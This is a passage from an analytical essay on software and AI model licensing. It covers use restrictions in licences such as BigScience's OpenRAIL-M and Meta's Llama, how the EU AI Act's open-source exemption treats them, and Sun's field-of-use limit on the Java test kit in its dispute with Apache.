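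Richard Fontana, a lawyer who used to help decide which licences counted as free, is less satisfied with the old definitions. Brockmeier (2026), in *The exploitation paradox in open source*, reports a talk in which Fontana described them as tied to an earlier technological world and blamed gatekeepers, himself included, for not wanting to revise them. He proposed new freedoms, such as the right to verify what code a service is running, but no use restrictions. In his slides he called licences with ethical restrictions "principled, but misdirected", and he regards all licences as brittle tools that cannot solve problems of this size. A critic can therefore think the definition badly out of date and still want to keep criterion 6.

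The definition has no legal force of its own in this dispute. Brockmeier reports Fontana's explanation that the Initiative tried and failed to register "open source" as a trademark. The Initiative can criticise Meta in public but cannot use a trademark to stop Meta from using the term. The premise about what open source means depends on how developers use the term, and would weaken if enough of them began to use the term differently.

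### Clauses close to the line

Whether a clause really withholds permission is usually obvious. A ban on surveillance withholds permission for surveillance. Some terms need more thought.

The Open Source Initiative rejects even a licence clause that forbids only what is already illegal. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License* includes such a clause, which requires use of the model to comply with "applicable laws and regulations". Under the Initiative's notes on criterion 5, a licence may warn people about export controls and remind them to obey the law, but it may not turn those controls into licence terms. The Free Software Foundation has almost the same rule, with an exception for export rules that are trivial in practice. It still sees these as a potential problem, because a later change in the law could make them significant.

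A licence term that requires obedience to local law adds a second penalty for breaking that law. Suppose a journalist uses a model to edit articles about corruption in a country that makes it a crime to insult officials. Under the MIT licence, the journalist has broken only the local law. Under a licence with the extra term, the journalist has also broken the developer's terms, and the developer can object even if it is based in a country where the articles would be legal. The Open Source Initiative asks what should happen when laws conflict or are unjust, and such a clause produces the wrong result in both cases. The practical harm is probably small, since few developers would pursue the journalist, but the clause still fails the Initiative's test because it makes permission depend on purpose.

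A developer might release weights under MIT and write on the model's page, "Please do not use this model for surveillance." The request doesn't withhold any permission, so the release still has an open-source licence. Someone who ignores the request may be behaving badly, but they have the same permission to use the model as everyone else.

A usage policy that is only a request has to be worded so that this is clear. Even a short phrase can read as an obligation, as "shall be used for Good" does in the text of the JSON licence. Meta clearly makes its Llama 3.1 use policy binding by incorporating it into the licence by reference. Alibaba's Qwen models, which mostly pair Apache 2.0 with a separate usage policy, are harder to classify. If Alibaba means the policy as advice, the licence is open source. If it means the policy to bind people who download the weights, the two documents are inconsistent.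 A cautious company will tend to follow the stricter one, so an ambiguous request can discourage lawful uses almost as much as a ban.

Moonshot AI lets anyone run Kimi K3 internally and requires a separate agreement only from large businesses that host models for others. The clause still fails criterion 6, because hosting models is a field of business, and criterion 5, because it treats companies differently according to their revenue. It also conflicts with criterion 7, because the separate agreement is an additional licence, and criterion 7 gives every recipient the same rights without one.

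This clause can affect users too. Most people will use K3 through a host, because it is too large to run at home. If Moonshot takes a share of the hosts' revenue, or refuses one of them, users may face higher prices or have fewer hosts to choose from.

An open-source licence can still place duties on hosts. The Affero GPL, a version of the best-known copyleft licence, requires anyone who offers a modified program as a network service to give the service's users the source code. Many hosting companies strongly dislike this requirement, but the Free Software Foundation accepts it because every host can comply without asking or paying for permission. Moonshot would have stayed much closer to the open-source rules if it had required all hosts to publish their changes to K3 instead of requiring some to negotiate.

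### Three models in one product

The rule against use restrictions also has a practical purpose, which is easiest to see when someone combines several works. Suppose a company builds an assistant for people caught in floods. Residents can send questions in any language, and every question passes through three models. A model under the BigScience licence translates it, Llama 4 drafts an answer, and Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 draws a picture to go with the answer.

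The Meta, BigScience and Tencent licences would restrict a company's assistant in different ways. If a resident asked how to treat an infected cut, the BigScience terms would forbid medical advice, but Meta's policy would probably allow an answer if a licensed clinician supervised the service. The BigScience terms would also forbid helping a family with an asylum form. They would allow the assistant to help run a regional water company's pumping stations, but Meta forbids the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta and Tencent both forbid military use, so neither would allow army engineers to use the assistant to rebuild a bridge. Tencent grants no licence at all in South Korea, so the company could not use Tencent's model to serve a city there.

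The company may do only what all three licences permit, so it may not use the product for flood relief, even though none of the three developers set out to ban that. If *F*₁, *F*₂ and *F*₃ are the sets of uses that the three licences forbid, the product's forbidden set is their union, *F*₁ ∪ *F*₂ ∪ *F*₃. Adding a component can enlarge this set but never shrink it.

BigScience also requires the company to write the bans into its customers' contracts. A charity that builds the assistant into its own app would be bound by all of the assistant's restrictions, plus the terms of the app's other components. If the company replaces the image model, someone has to compare the lists of restrictions again.

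The problem grows faster when the lists overlap less. If each licence forbids 5% of the tasks that customers might want, and the lists are unrelated, a product with *n* such components can be used for 0.95ⁿ of those tasks. That is about 86% with three components and 0.6% with a hundred. If all the lists were identical, the share would stay at 95% however many components there were. Real lists are somewhere in between, since the licences that McDuff and colleagues compared shared a few bans and differed on the rest.

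Stallman was thinking of operating systems, which contain hundreds of programs that call on one another. He imagined one program banned from meat processing, another banned only for pigs, and a third allowed for every vegetable except spinach. Users would have to check all the licences before each task, and he expected most to give up and buy a proprietary system. AI products do not yet combine hundreds of separately licensed models, so his forecast fits them less well. A company with three models can also limit the disruption by sending medical questions through a different translator. But it needs a lawyer to tell it which questions are medical, which it would not need if all three licences were permissive.

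McDuff and colleagues recommend standard clauses, which would help considerably. If every developer chose restrictions from the same short list, the combined restrictions from several licences could never go beyond that list. The licences would still not meet criterion 6, but standard clauses would address much of the practical complaint.

### Why GPLv3 cannot absorb the bans

The GNU General Public License bars distributors from adding restrictions. Version 3 (GPLv3) lists the few additional terms that people may attach, such as a requirement to preserve author credits, but the list does not include a ban on use for surveillance or medical advice.

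A developer who merges GPLv3 code with material under the BigScience licence into a single work may use it privately but may not distribute it. The BigScience licence requires the developer to bind recipients to its thirteen bans, and GPLv3 forbids this.

The conflict arises only if the program and the weights form one work. The Open Source Initiative explains in its notes on criterion 9 that the GPL does not apply to other programs merely because they are distributed on the same disk as a GPL program. A GPLv3 program that loads a separate file of weights might be a similar case, and each part would then keep its own licence. Developers cannot be sure, because the test was developed for code linked to other code, and weights are neither quite a program nor quite an ordinary document that a program opens.

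A developer who owns all the rights might try to avoid the conflict by publishing a model under "GPLv3, except that nobody may use it for surveillance". Software Freedom Conservancy's *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026) describes how companies in the 1990s did something similar, putting a copy of GPL version 2 in one file and a ban on commercial distribution in another. Users who had believed the first file were stuck with the ban. The drafters of version 3 therefore added a clause that lets recipients remove further restrictions. On the Conservancy's reading, a user could delete the surveillance ban.

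Courts may not accept that reading. In litigation over the database Neo4j, an early US ruling rejected it for the Affero version of the same clause. The Conservancy, in *Bad Early Court Decision for AGPLv3 Has Not Yet Been Appealed*, urged anyone facing a similar dispute to contact it. If courts follow that ruling, an owner could enforce such a ban, but the result would still not be open source, whatever the file was called.

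### Degrees, other names and OpenMDW

Many people who deal with AI models do not need a yes-or-no answer on whether a licence is open source. PEReN, a French government centre for digital regulation, prefers models with a high degree of openness but a licence that "does not allow unethical usage", according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025). The centre evidently treats openness as a matter of degree and values a use restriction for separate reasons. This is a sensible way to choose a model, because a researcher can learn far more from BLOOM, which has thirteen forbidden uses but makes its data and code available, than from a model released only as weights under the MIT licence.

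A scale of openness is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a particular use, such as giving medical advice, is allowed, because a licence either permits that use or doesn't. Scales also let a developer make up for a restrictive licence with good documentation, and then advertise the total as "open". The Free Software Foundation recognises that nonfree programs fall short by different amounts, but regards them all as equally unethical. Few people who have compared Llama 4 with a model available only through a paid service will agree, since Llama 4 at least lets them fine-tune and run their own copy.

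Separate names avoid most of this trouble. "Open weight" means that people can download the parameters, but they have to read the licence to learn its terms. "OpenRAIL" is more awkward because, although it refers to the restrictions, it begins with a word that many readers will take as short for open source. Fontana thinks that, because of how developers have used the word, calling an AI model "open" now signals little more than that it is public. If he is right, the longer labels matter more, and a developer who wants to be understood should state the use restrictions next to the label.

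Developers who want no use restrictions have mostly borrowed licences written for program code, which leaves some doubt about what those licences cover when applied to weights. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, published OpenMDW ("open model, data and weights") in 2025 to deal with this. It licenses everything the developer supplies, including weights, code, data and documentation, under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. It has no list of forbidden uses and places no obligations on the model's outputs, so a user may train a rival model on them. People who redistribute the material must keep the licence and the notices of origin, and anyone who starts a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent loses the permission.

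OpenMDW addresses the objection that software licences do not fit models, and it does not restrict use. However, a developer need not release everything the licence could cover and can apply it to weights alone. Those weights would not meet the Open Source AI Definition until the developer also described the training data and published the code.

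## How the EU AI Act treats licences that limit use

In the European Union, a developer's legal duties depend partly on whether a model's licence counts as open source. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, exempts some developers from documentation duties if they release a model under a "free and open-source licence". The Act does not define that phrase, according to *Open Source and AI*, an analysis by the French consultancy inno3. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, published its interpretation in July 2025. Like the Open Source Definition, this interpretation rejects most limits on use, but it allows some bans that protect the public.

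### What the exemption is worth

The duties fall on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Giving the model away can count as placing it on the market. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model with a billion parameters typically reaches that figure when trained on a large amount of data.

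Article 53(2) of the Act exempts a provider whose licence qualifies from writing technical documentation for regulators and from preparing information for companies that build the model into their products. Article 54(6) exempts a qualifying provider based outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Every provider must still adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, because published weights reveal little about the data used to train them.

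The exemption probably saves little for Meta, which has a large legal department, but it matters more to a university group or a small foreign company with no office in Europe. A developer that fails to qualify may still publish its model and keep its use restrictions, but it has to do the paperwork. This includes information for product makers, which must cover the model's acceptable use policy, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A developer that loses the exemption because of its use restrictions must therefore explain them to the businesses most likely to need that information.

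The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, though models that use only some of their parameters at a time need less.

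Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk have all the ordinary duties, whatever licence they use. They must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. For the largest open-weight models, the choice between MIT and a restrictive licence may therefore not affect these duties.

Most people who fine-tune a model are not affected. The Commission regards them as providers only if they change the model significantly, and its rough test is whether they used more than a third of the original training compute. A start-up that fine-tunes a BigScience model on medical text would rarely use that much.

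### Limits that disqualify a licence

The Commission requires a licence to let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence that lacks any of these rights does not qualify. The guidelines and the Open Source Definition agree about most kinds of term:

| Licence term | Commission's guidelines | Open Source Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Credit to the developer, or copyleft | Allowed | Allowed |
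| Non-commercial or research use only | Disqualifies | Fails criterion 6 |
| Extra licence above a number of users | Disqualifies | Fails criterion 5 |
| Separate commercial licence for particular uses | Disqualifies | Fails criteria 6 and 7 |
| Ban on redistribution | Disqualifies | Fails criterion 1 |
| Ban on a dangerous use | Allowed if the risk is significant and the ban is proportionate and non-discriminatory | Fails criterion 6 |

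The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms do not include a ban on training rival models. But such a ban should also disqualify a licence, because it restricts use and protects the developer's market instead of the public.

The guidelines are stricter than the Open Source Definition about money because they cover how the developer earns money from the model as well as the licence. A developer loses the exemption if users must buy support before they can get the model, or if it offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there. Requiring personal data has the same effect unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. A download form that collects email addresses for marketing could therefore disqualify a model even if its licence meets the requirements. Optional paid services are acceptable. Moonshot AI's rule for large hosts of Kimi K3 seems to fail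 on two grounds, because it requires a separate commercial licence and, if Moonshot charges for that licence, it is also a form of monetisation.

The guidelines require less disclosure of training data and code than the Open Source Initiative's separate definition for AI. A provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but not the training code or a detailed account of the data. inno3 argues that such a broad legal definition encourages "open-washing", in which a company advertises a model as open while keeping most of it secret. The Commission's list of disqualifying terms partly addresses this criticism by excluding non-commercial licences, but a company that publishes weights under the MIT licence and keeps its training code secret can still qualify.

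### Bans meant to protect safety

Two passages on use restrictions in the guidelines are hard to reconcile. Under paragraph 80, a licence should allow use "without any restrictions" except those that ensure credit to the developer and distribution on the same or comparable terms. This is close to the Free Software Foundation's freedom 0 and, read alone, would exclude every behavioural use clause.

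Paragraph 84 starts with a similar rule, but requires only that a licence "generally permit use for any purpose". It allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" for applications or domains where use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and rest on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users.

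Paragraph 80 is best read as the rule and paragraph 84 as an exception, because otherwise the sentence on safety terms would have no effect. But paragraph 80 does not mention the exception, and readers can easily miss it. The law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* covers the permitted and disqualifying terms in some detail but does not mention that a licence may ban dangerous uses.

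Even on the generous reading, a developer has to guess how the Commission would apply the exception. The guidelines give no example of an acceptable ban. A ban on using a model to develop biological weapons would be easy to defend, since the danger is grave and honest users would lose almost nothing. A ban on all medical advice is harder to defend, because it also stops uses that would improve people's health. The Commission does not say whether it would disqualify a whole licence over one excessive ban or disregard that ban and accept the rest.

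The guidelines also leave it unclear whether pass-through clauses are allowed. Recipients should be able to release a modified model on different terms, even proprietary ones, except that the developer may require the same or comparable terms. This exception suits copyleft, and a developer could argue that it also covers a duty to pass on safety bans, but the guidelines do not say so.

The Commission describes free and open-source licensing as making "use of copyright", although it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights. The Commission presumably did not mean to exclude every model licence if copyright turns out not to cover them.

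### MIT, OpenRAIL-M and Llama

The MIT licence is permissive and meets the Commission's conditions. DeepSeek releases its downloadable weights mainly under this licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It should not lose the exemption by also offering a hosted service, because anyone can take the weights without paying for the service. To qualify, a developer still has to describe the model's architecture, capabilities and limitations and explain how to build it into a product, so uploading bare weights under an MIT licence is not enough.

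It is uncertain whether BigScience's OpenRAIL-M licence qualifies. It fails under paragraph 80 because it forbids thirteen uses, so it can qualify only if those bans fit the safety exception. Some of them have a good chance of fitting. The AI Act itself treats many uses of AI in law enforcement and border management as high-risk, so the Commission would struggle to deny that AI in these areas can threaten fundamental rights. But BigScience's ban on uses in these areas would also apply to a charity that helps refugees, which is hard to call proportionate.

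Other bans fit less well. BigScience forbids disparaging people, which could cover satire about a politician. It also requires users to put a notice on any machine-generated content they publish. The Act's disclosure rules for people who use AI are narrower, covering deepfakes and text that informs the public on matters of public interest, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown. Another problem lies outside the licence's list of bans. BigScience reserves the right to restrict the model remotely, but the Commission wants a guarantee that the developer will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use.

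The full BigScience text probably does not qualify for the exemption. BigCode's version has a better chance, because its bans on medical, justice and asylum uses are narrower. A developer that wanted both the exemption and some use restrictions would do better to write its own short list and state the danger that each ban addresses.

The Llama 4 licence clearly fails the licence test, because the Commission names user thresholds like Meta's as disqualifying. Removing the threshold would not be enough, because Meta also excludes the European Union from its multimodal Llama 4 models, and the Commission expects anyone interested to be able to obtain a model. The policy's ban on operating critical infrastructure might pass as a safety term, though it makes no exception for careful operators. Meta's later model Muse Glimmer, released under Apache 2.0, should pass the test.

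### The courts and the first enforcement steps

The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. They do not bind providers or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. The Court could be more lenient than the Commission. Article 53(2) requires a licence that "allows for" use but does not add "for any purpose", so a developer could argue that a licence that bans a few uses still meets the requirement.

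The Court could also be stricter than the Commission. Recital 102, in the Act's preamble, refers to models that users can "freely" use and makes no exception for safety terms. Recitals are not binding but show what the legislators intended, according to the law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). The safety exception therefore has less support in the text than the rest of the Commission's reading. A developer that relies on it probably faces little risk for now, because only the Commission enforces these duties, and it would have to contradict its own guidelines to penalise the developer.

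The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It could then evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before August 2025, which include Llama 4. The Commission's help desk for the Act says that later versions built from the same main training run count as the same model, so the 2027 deadline can apply to a new release.

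EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval on 29 June. Mayer Brown says the changes began to apply on 27 July. The firm's list of changes includes later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, but no change to the open-source exemption. The firm also gives 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, probably by mistake, since the Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025 and has the same compute threshold.

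The European Commission's official answers have not settled the doubt about safety terms. The Commission says in its general FAQ that a licence must be "truly" free and open-source, which does not resolve borderline cases. The help desk repeats the conditions for the exemption and refers readers to the guidelines.

Enforcement has so far concentrated on dangerous incidents at AI companies. On 29 August 2026 the Commission confirmed its first requests for information, which were about systemic risk. Huxiu reports that they went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that the Commission did not publish the full list. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by 24 November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents. Neither account mentions a licence dispute.

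Such a dispute may never become public. The Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use its formal powers only if those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. A developer could learn in private that one of its bans is too broad and quietly rewrite it, and other developers with the same clause would not know.

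## How Sun's test-kit licence limited the use of Apache's Java

Sun and Apache negotiated over the Java test kit in private for about eight months. On 10 April 2007, Apache published a letter to Sun's chief executive, Jonathan Schwartz. *Open Letter to Sun Microsystems* (Magnusson, 2007) objected to the limits on use in Sun's terms. The kit was a set of tests, and under the Java rules an implementation received its patent and copyright permissions only if it passed them. Sun could therefore limit how people used Apache's software, even though Apache was writing that software itself.

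### From a specification to permission

A Java program runs on a virtual machine, a program that carries out its instructions, and uses a library of ready-made functions. Different organisations can write their own versions of this software, and a Java program should behave the same way on all of them. A specification therefore defines what every version must do. Apache's Harmony project set out to implement the specification for Java SE, the standard edition.

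Since December 1998, companies and individuals have written Java specifications through the Java Community Process, which Sun created. The member that proposes a specification becomes its specification lead and recruits an expert group to write it. The group must also produce a reference implementation (a working example) and a test kit. Sun led the work on Java SE 5, the version Apache wanted to test Harmony against, and owned the test kit for that version.

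An independent implementation follows the specification without using the lead's code. Harmony's developers wrote their code from scratch or took it from other open-source projects, so they did not need a copyright licence for Sun's program. They could still infringe a patent, because a patent covers an invention no matter who writes the code. If a specification requires a patented technique, every complete implementation has to use it. Patents and other rights that no implementer can avoid are called necessary IP.

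Without a rule about necessary IP, a company could join an expert group, get its own patented technique into the specification and then charge everyone who implemented it. The Java Specification Participation Agreement (JSPA), the contract that members sign, is meant to prevent this. Under the October 2015 text, Oracle's *Java Specification Participation Agreement*, members license their contributions to the specification lead. The lead must then offer the collected rights, free of charge, to anyone whose independent implementation meets three conditions. Sun Microsystems' *Java 2 Platform Standard Edition Development Kit 5.0 Specification* (2004) sets the same conditions for Java SE 5:

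- The implementation must include everything that the specification requires.
- It must not change or add to the parts of the library whose names Sun reserved, such as those beginning with "java".
- It must pass the test kit.

Apache could write a complete library and leave the reserved names alone without Sun's help, but it needed a licence from Sun to run the test kit. It could not substitute its own tests, because the conditions required Sun's kit. The Java developer Colebourne (2009) explained in *A question of IP* that the members' rights all went to Sun, that Sun granted them only to implementations that had passed the test, and that Sun set the terms for taking the test.

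Sun therefore controlled access even to patents that belonged to other companies. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *FAQ Open Letter to Sun Microsystems*, every member of the Java SE expert group probably held some of the IP needed to implement Java. Even if a company contributed its patents so that anyone could implement Java, implementers had to accept Sun's terms for the tests before they received rights to those patents.

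It is less clear how much risk Harmony's users faced without the grant. Neither the letter nor the FAQ names a patent that Harmony would infringe. A reader called Patrick commented on Colebourne's post that anyone could already download Harmony and that Sun had never, as far as Patrick knew, threatened to sue the project. Patrick thought Apache lacked only the right to call its software Java. Colebourne replied that Sun could still sue, and that these downloads were unofficial "milestone" builds. Another reader asked why a milestone would infringe any less than a final release. Colebourne had no good answer, since calling a build a milestone does not change which patents the code uses.

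The Apache Software Foundation made the more modest claim that it could ship Harmony untested, and would do so for milestone releases, but could never call the result compatible or assure users that they had the necessary rights. That seems right. Sun could not stop Apache from publishing its own code, but it could withhold an assurance that is important to a company planning to build a product on that code.

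### What the limit covered

Sun did not publish the terms it offered Apache in 2006, so the best account of them comes from Apache, which was a party to the dispute. The Apache Software Foundation gave the example of a tested build of Harmony for Linux, running on an ordinary Dell desktop. Under Sun's terms, people could not freely use the same computer and software once the computer was in a closed cabinet, as an information kiosk in a shopping mall or as part of an airport X-ray machine.

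Oracle's published test-kit licences make this account believable. They define the field of use as products for "General Purpose Desktop Computers and Servers", meaning computers that the end user controls and uses for general work such as email, web browsing and office documents. The definition excludes products with a dedicated function, such as industrial control systems, mobile phones, kiosks, television set-top boxes, Blu-ray players and printers. An airport X-ray machine is not among the listed examples, but it plainly has a dedicated function.

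Sun had a commercial reason to draw the line there. Its *JDK 5.0 Source Code & Licensing Overview* offered Sun's own Java free for desktop computers but warned that embedded devices and other environments might require a licence fee. The terms for commercial users in its *Sun Community Source License Version 2.3* (2004) have a blank for "Field of Use" directly above one for "Royalty per Unit", so Sun could charge a different royalty in each market. A kiosk maker that could get a tested Java from Apache for nothing, with all the patent rights, would have less reason to pay Sun.

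Magnusson accused Sun of protecting part of its commercial Java business at the expense of Apache's software. Apache said companies could not use Harmony to avoid Sun's fees, because anyone who changed the code would need their own test-kit licence. But it admitted that a company could avoid the fees by shipping Apache's tested files unchanged instead of its own Java. The company would still need a separate licence to use the Java brand, but a kiosk maker may not care about carrying a Java logo. Sun's worry about lost revenue was therefore reasonable, whether or not its contract allowed it to act on that worry.

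Java test-kit licences did not normally limit the field of use. Apache had signed more than 15 others with Sun, including one for Java EE, the enterprise edition, and according to the Apache Software Foundation none of them had such a limit. Oracle's *Stand-Alone TCK License Agreement* (2013), for Java EE 7, follows much the same template but also has no field-of-use clause. Oracle instead charged commercial licensees for each product, either $350,000 a year or $100,000 plus 2% of related revenue, up to $700,000. Oracle could therefore earn money from a test kit without dividing up the market, though these fees would not have replaced royalties from kiosk makers who switched to a free Harmony.

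Other members may have had little warning of the limit on Java SE 5 (also called J2SE 1.5). In the Java Community Process's *J2SE 1.5 Business Terms*, a summary provided before the release, Sun promised qualified non-profits the test kit free of charge, without support or trademark rights. Other licensees might have to buy support, starting at $50,000 a year. The summary does not mention a field of use. Sun may already have had the limit in mind, since the summary covers only the principal terms, but a limit that rules out whole industries seems important enough to include.

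### The licence for Java SE 28

Oracle still uses the clause. In May 2026 it filed the specification and test-kit licences for Java SE 28, which it plans to release in March 2027. The specification licence, Oracle's *Java SE 28* (2027), still grants patent and copyright rights only for implementations that pass the test kit. The test-kit licence, *Stand-Alone TCK License Agreement* (2027), contains the definition of general-purpose computers in an exhibit, but the exhibit lists the specification as Java SE 21, not Java SE 28.

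This is probably a leftover. The same licence sets a deadline of "one hundred twenty (180) days", and Oracle's *Stand-Alone TCK License Agreement* (2017), for Java SE 9, has the same mistake. Oracle seems to copy the text from release to release without checking it closely, and may correct the exhibit before March.

Oracle's agreement defines "Field of Use" as the relevant market segments for tested products and specifies them in the exhibit, but no other provision uses the term. Nothing in the agreement expressly forbids a licensee to distribute a tested product for kiosks. By contrast, a licence for a Java program from around the time of Java 6, which the software company Broadcom reproduces, has almost the same list of excluded devices, with netbooks added, and states that they are "not licensed under this Agreement". The test-kit exhibit lacks those words. Oracle would presumably argue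 that the exhibit is part of the contract and that the field would be pointless if it did not limit the licence. A licensee could reply that a definition no clause uses does not restrict anything, but few companies would want to risk a kiosk business on that argument.

For a project like Harmony, the rules on what counts as a "Product" would now be a bigger obstacle than the field of use. A licensee may distribute tested code that implements a substantial part of Java only in a Product. Oracle requires a Product to add significant functions and value, and to have a main purpose substantially different from that of a stand-alone Java implementation. The licensee also may not market it as a substitute for one. An accounting package with Java built in could qualify, but Harmony could not, even on an ordinary desktop, because its whole purpose was to implement Java.

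Oracle included this rule in the 2017 licence for Java SE 9, but not in the 2013 licence for Java EE 7. Apache did not complain of such a rule in its letter or its FAQ, so Sun probably did not include one in the terms it offered in 2006.

A commercial licensee pays Oracle $100,000 a year for the Java SE kit, with basic support included. Qualified non-profits and individuals pay nothing, but they must use the kit for a "non-commercial" implementation. Oracle defines this as one that nobody uses for strategic advantage against Oracle "and/or" that nobody uses for direct or indirect commercial gain, and the definition extends to software derived from the licensee's version. Apache could hardly promise this, since any company may build a business on its code.

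A non-profit might be able to challenge that condition, because Oracle's licence applies its own definition of a qualified non-profit only "so long as not inconsistent" with the requirements of the Java Community Process. The JSPA's definition requires only that no commercial interest effectively controls the organisation and that the organisation uses the kit to develop and distribute a compatible implementation.

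The rules on redistribution also favour non-commercial use. Each copy of a tested product must carry a notice from Oracle stating that anyone who redistributes it for commercial gain receives no licence to Oracle's rights. Anyone who redistributes it, commercially or not, must keep it compatible and put Oracle's compliance logo on it, which requires a separate trademark licence. Open-source projects may publish unfinished builds if they label them with a word such as "UNTESTED", warn people before the download and do not promote them.

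Oracle's licensees may not pass on the rights it grants them, except to makers of later products that meet all the requirements themselves. Unlike BigScience, Oracle does not make licensees write its restrictions into their own contracts. A recipient who falls outside the exception therefore has no permission from Oracle, though they haven't broken any promise to it.

### Why Apache refused

According to the Apache Software Foundation, Sun agreed that Apache should have the test kit for free, and Apache did not object to Sun charging companies for it, so the dispute was not about cost.

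Sun's limit conflicted with Apache's own licence. The Apache License 2.0 is perpetual and irrevocable, and it lets anyone sublicense the software for any use. If Apache had accepted Sun's terms, it would have given a kiosk maker a licence that seemed to allow any use, while knowing that Sun had not permitted use in kiosks. The limit also conflicted with freedom 0 and the Open Source Definition. Magnusson concluded that the limit would prevent Apache from distributing Harmony under any open-source licence.

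That conclusion is a little too strong on the wording alone. The limit concerned rights held by Sun and the expert group, so Apache could have left the text of its licence unchanged. But users would then have had to find out about a separate agreement between Apache and Sun before they knew what they could safely do with the software, and Apache tries to spare its users such surprises.

Sun could have offered to lift the limit only for code under the Apache licence. The Apache Software Foundation rejected this idea in advance for two reasons. One was that recipients may sublicense the code. If a company passed Harmony to a machine maker under the company's own terms, the machine maker would have the same code but not under the Apache licence, so the exemption might not apply.

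The other reason was that an exemption for one licence would discriminate against the rest. Other groups writing free versions of Java, such as GNU Classpath, would still have faced the limit. Apache made the same objection to an exemption for the GPL alone. Sun might have found that exemption attractive, because it was planning to release its own Java under a version of the GPL.

Sun could have solved the sublicensing problem by exempting Harmony's code, whatever licence people later received it under. But any kiosk maker could then have used Apache's tested build, and Sun would have lost most of the protection it wanted. The exemption also would not have helped the other projects. Apache asked Sun to remove the limit for everyone, which was the only change that would have met both objections.

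### Whether Sun had promised otherwise

Apache argued that Sun had already agreed to license the kit without such a limit. Before 2002, the Java rules did not allow anyone to distribute an independent implementation under an open-source licence. A specification lead could also bundle its test kit with its own implementation, which forced others to use the lead's IP, as the Gartner analyst Mark Driver explained in *JCP Embraces Open-Source Licensing*. In 2002, Apache led the effort to change the JSPA, and Sun publicly committed to allowing open-source implementations of its specifications. Java SE 5 was the first version of the standard edition released under the new rules.

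Magnusson relied mainly on section 5.C of the JSPA, in which a specification lead agrees not to "impose any contractual condition or covenant" that would limit a licensee's right to create or distribute independent implementations. Magnusson also cited section 5.B, which requires the lead to license the necessary IP free of charge to every compatible implementation. On this reading, Sun could not use the test-kit licence to restrict rights that section 5.B required it to grant.

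Sun had at least two possible answers. It could argue that the promise in section 5.C covers only the specification licence, which had no field-of-use limit, and that section 5.F governs the test kit. The promise comes directly after the rules for the specification licence, and the next sentence lists what else "the Spec License" may contain. Sun could also point out that the promise protects the right to "create or distribute" an implementation and does not mention the right to use one. On that reading, Apache would still have been free to write Harmony and give it away.

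Apache's reading fits the purpose of the agreement better. The promise refers to "any" contractual condition, and a free patent licence is worth much less if getting it requires passing a test that comes with restrictions. The distinction between distribution and use is also weak for open-source software, because Apache distributes its code by giving people permission to use it. Still, a judge who followed the wording closely could have sided with Sun.

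Section 5.F.I of the JSPA requires the lead to offer the test kit on terms that are "non-discriminatory, fair and reasonable", but otherwise leaves the terms to the lead's "reasonable discretion". Apache could cite the more than 15 other test kits that came without a field limit as evidence of discrimination, but the comparison is weak. A duty not to discriminate usually means treating similar licensees alike, and Sun might have offered everyone the same terms for Java SE. Apache would have had a better case if Sun sold device makers licences for the fields it denied Apache. Even then, Sun could answer that those companies paid for the wider field, while the agreement entitled a non-profit only to a free licence and did not specify its scope.

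Section 5.F.IV, which Magnusson did not cite, sets the most specific limit on Sun's discretion. It allows a lead to narrow the scope of its licences for the reference implementation or test kit only through compatibility requirements and certain patent terms. A ban on kiosks is neither, so the clause, read alone, seems to settle the matter in Apache's favour.

However, the same clause makes an exception for the company that runs the Java Community Process, which was then Sun. That company does not have to change its existing Java licences or leave comparable provisions out of future ones. Sun could have argued that it had long licensed Java by field of use and was only continuing to do so. The blank in its 2004 source licence shows that it did so by then, but the exception protects provisions comparable to those in place at the time of the agreement. To test that argument, someone would have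 had to compare the terms Sun offered Apache with Sun's licences from about 2002.

Sun's exception would not have disposed of the whole claim, though. It applies to section 5.F.IV and to a rule on reciprocal patent licences, and leaves the promise in section 5.C and the standard of fairness in section 5.F.I in place. The JSPA also states that the exception does not release the company from its duty to license the test kit separately from its own code. Apache therefore had a serious argument, but not the plain breach that Magnusson described. (This comparison uses the 2015 text. The passages that Magnusson and Colebourne quoted from Sun's version match it apart from the company's name, and the exception presumably does too.)

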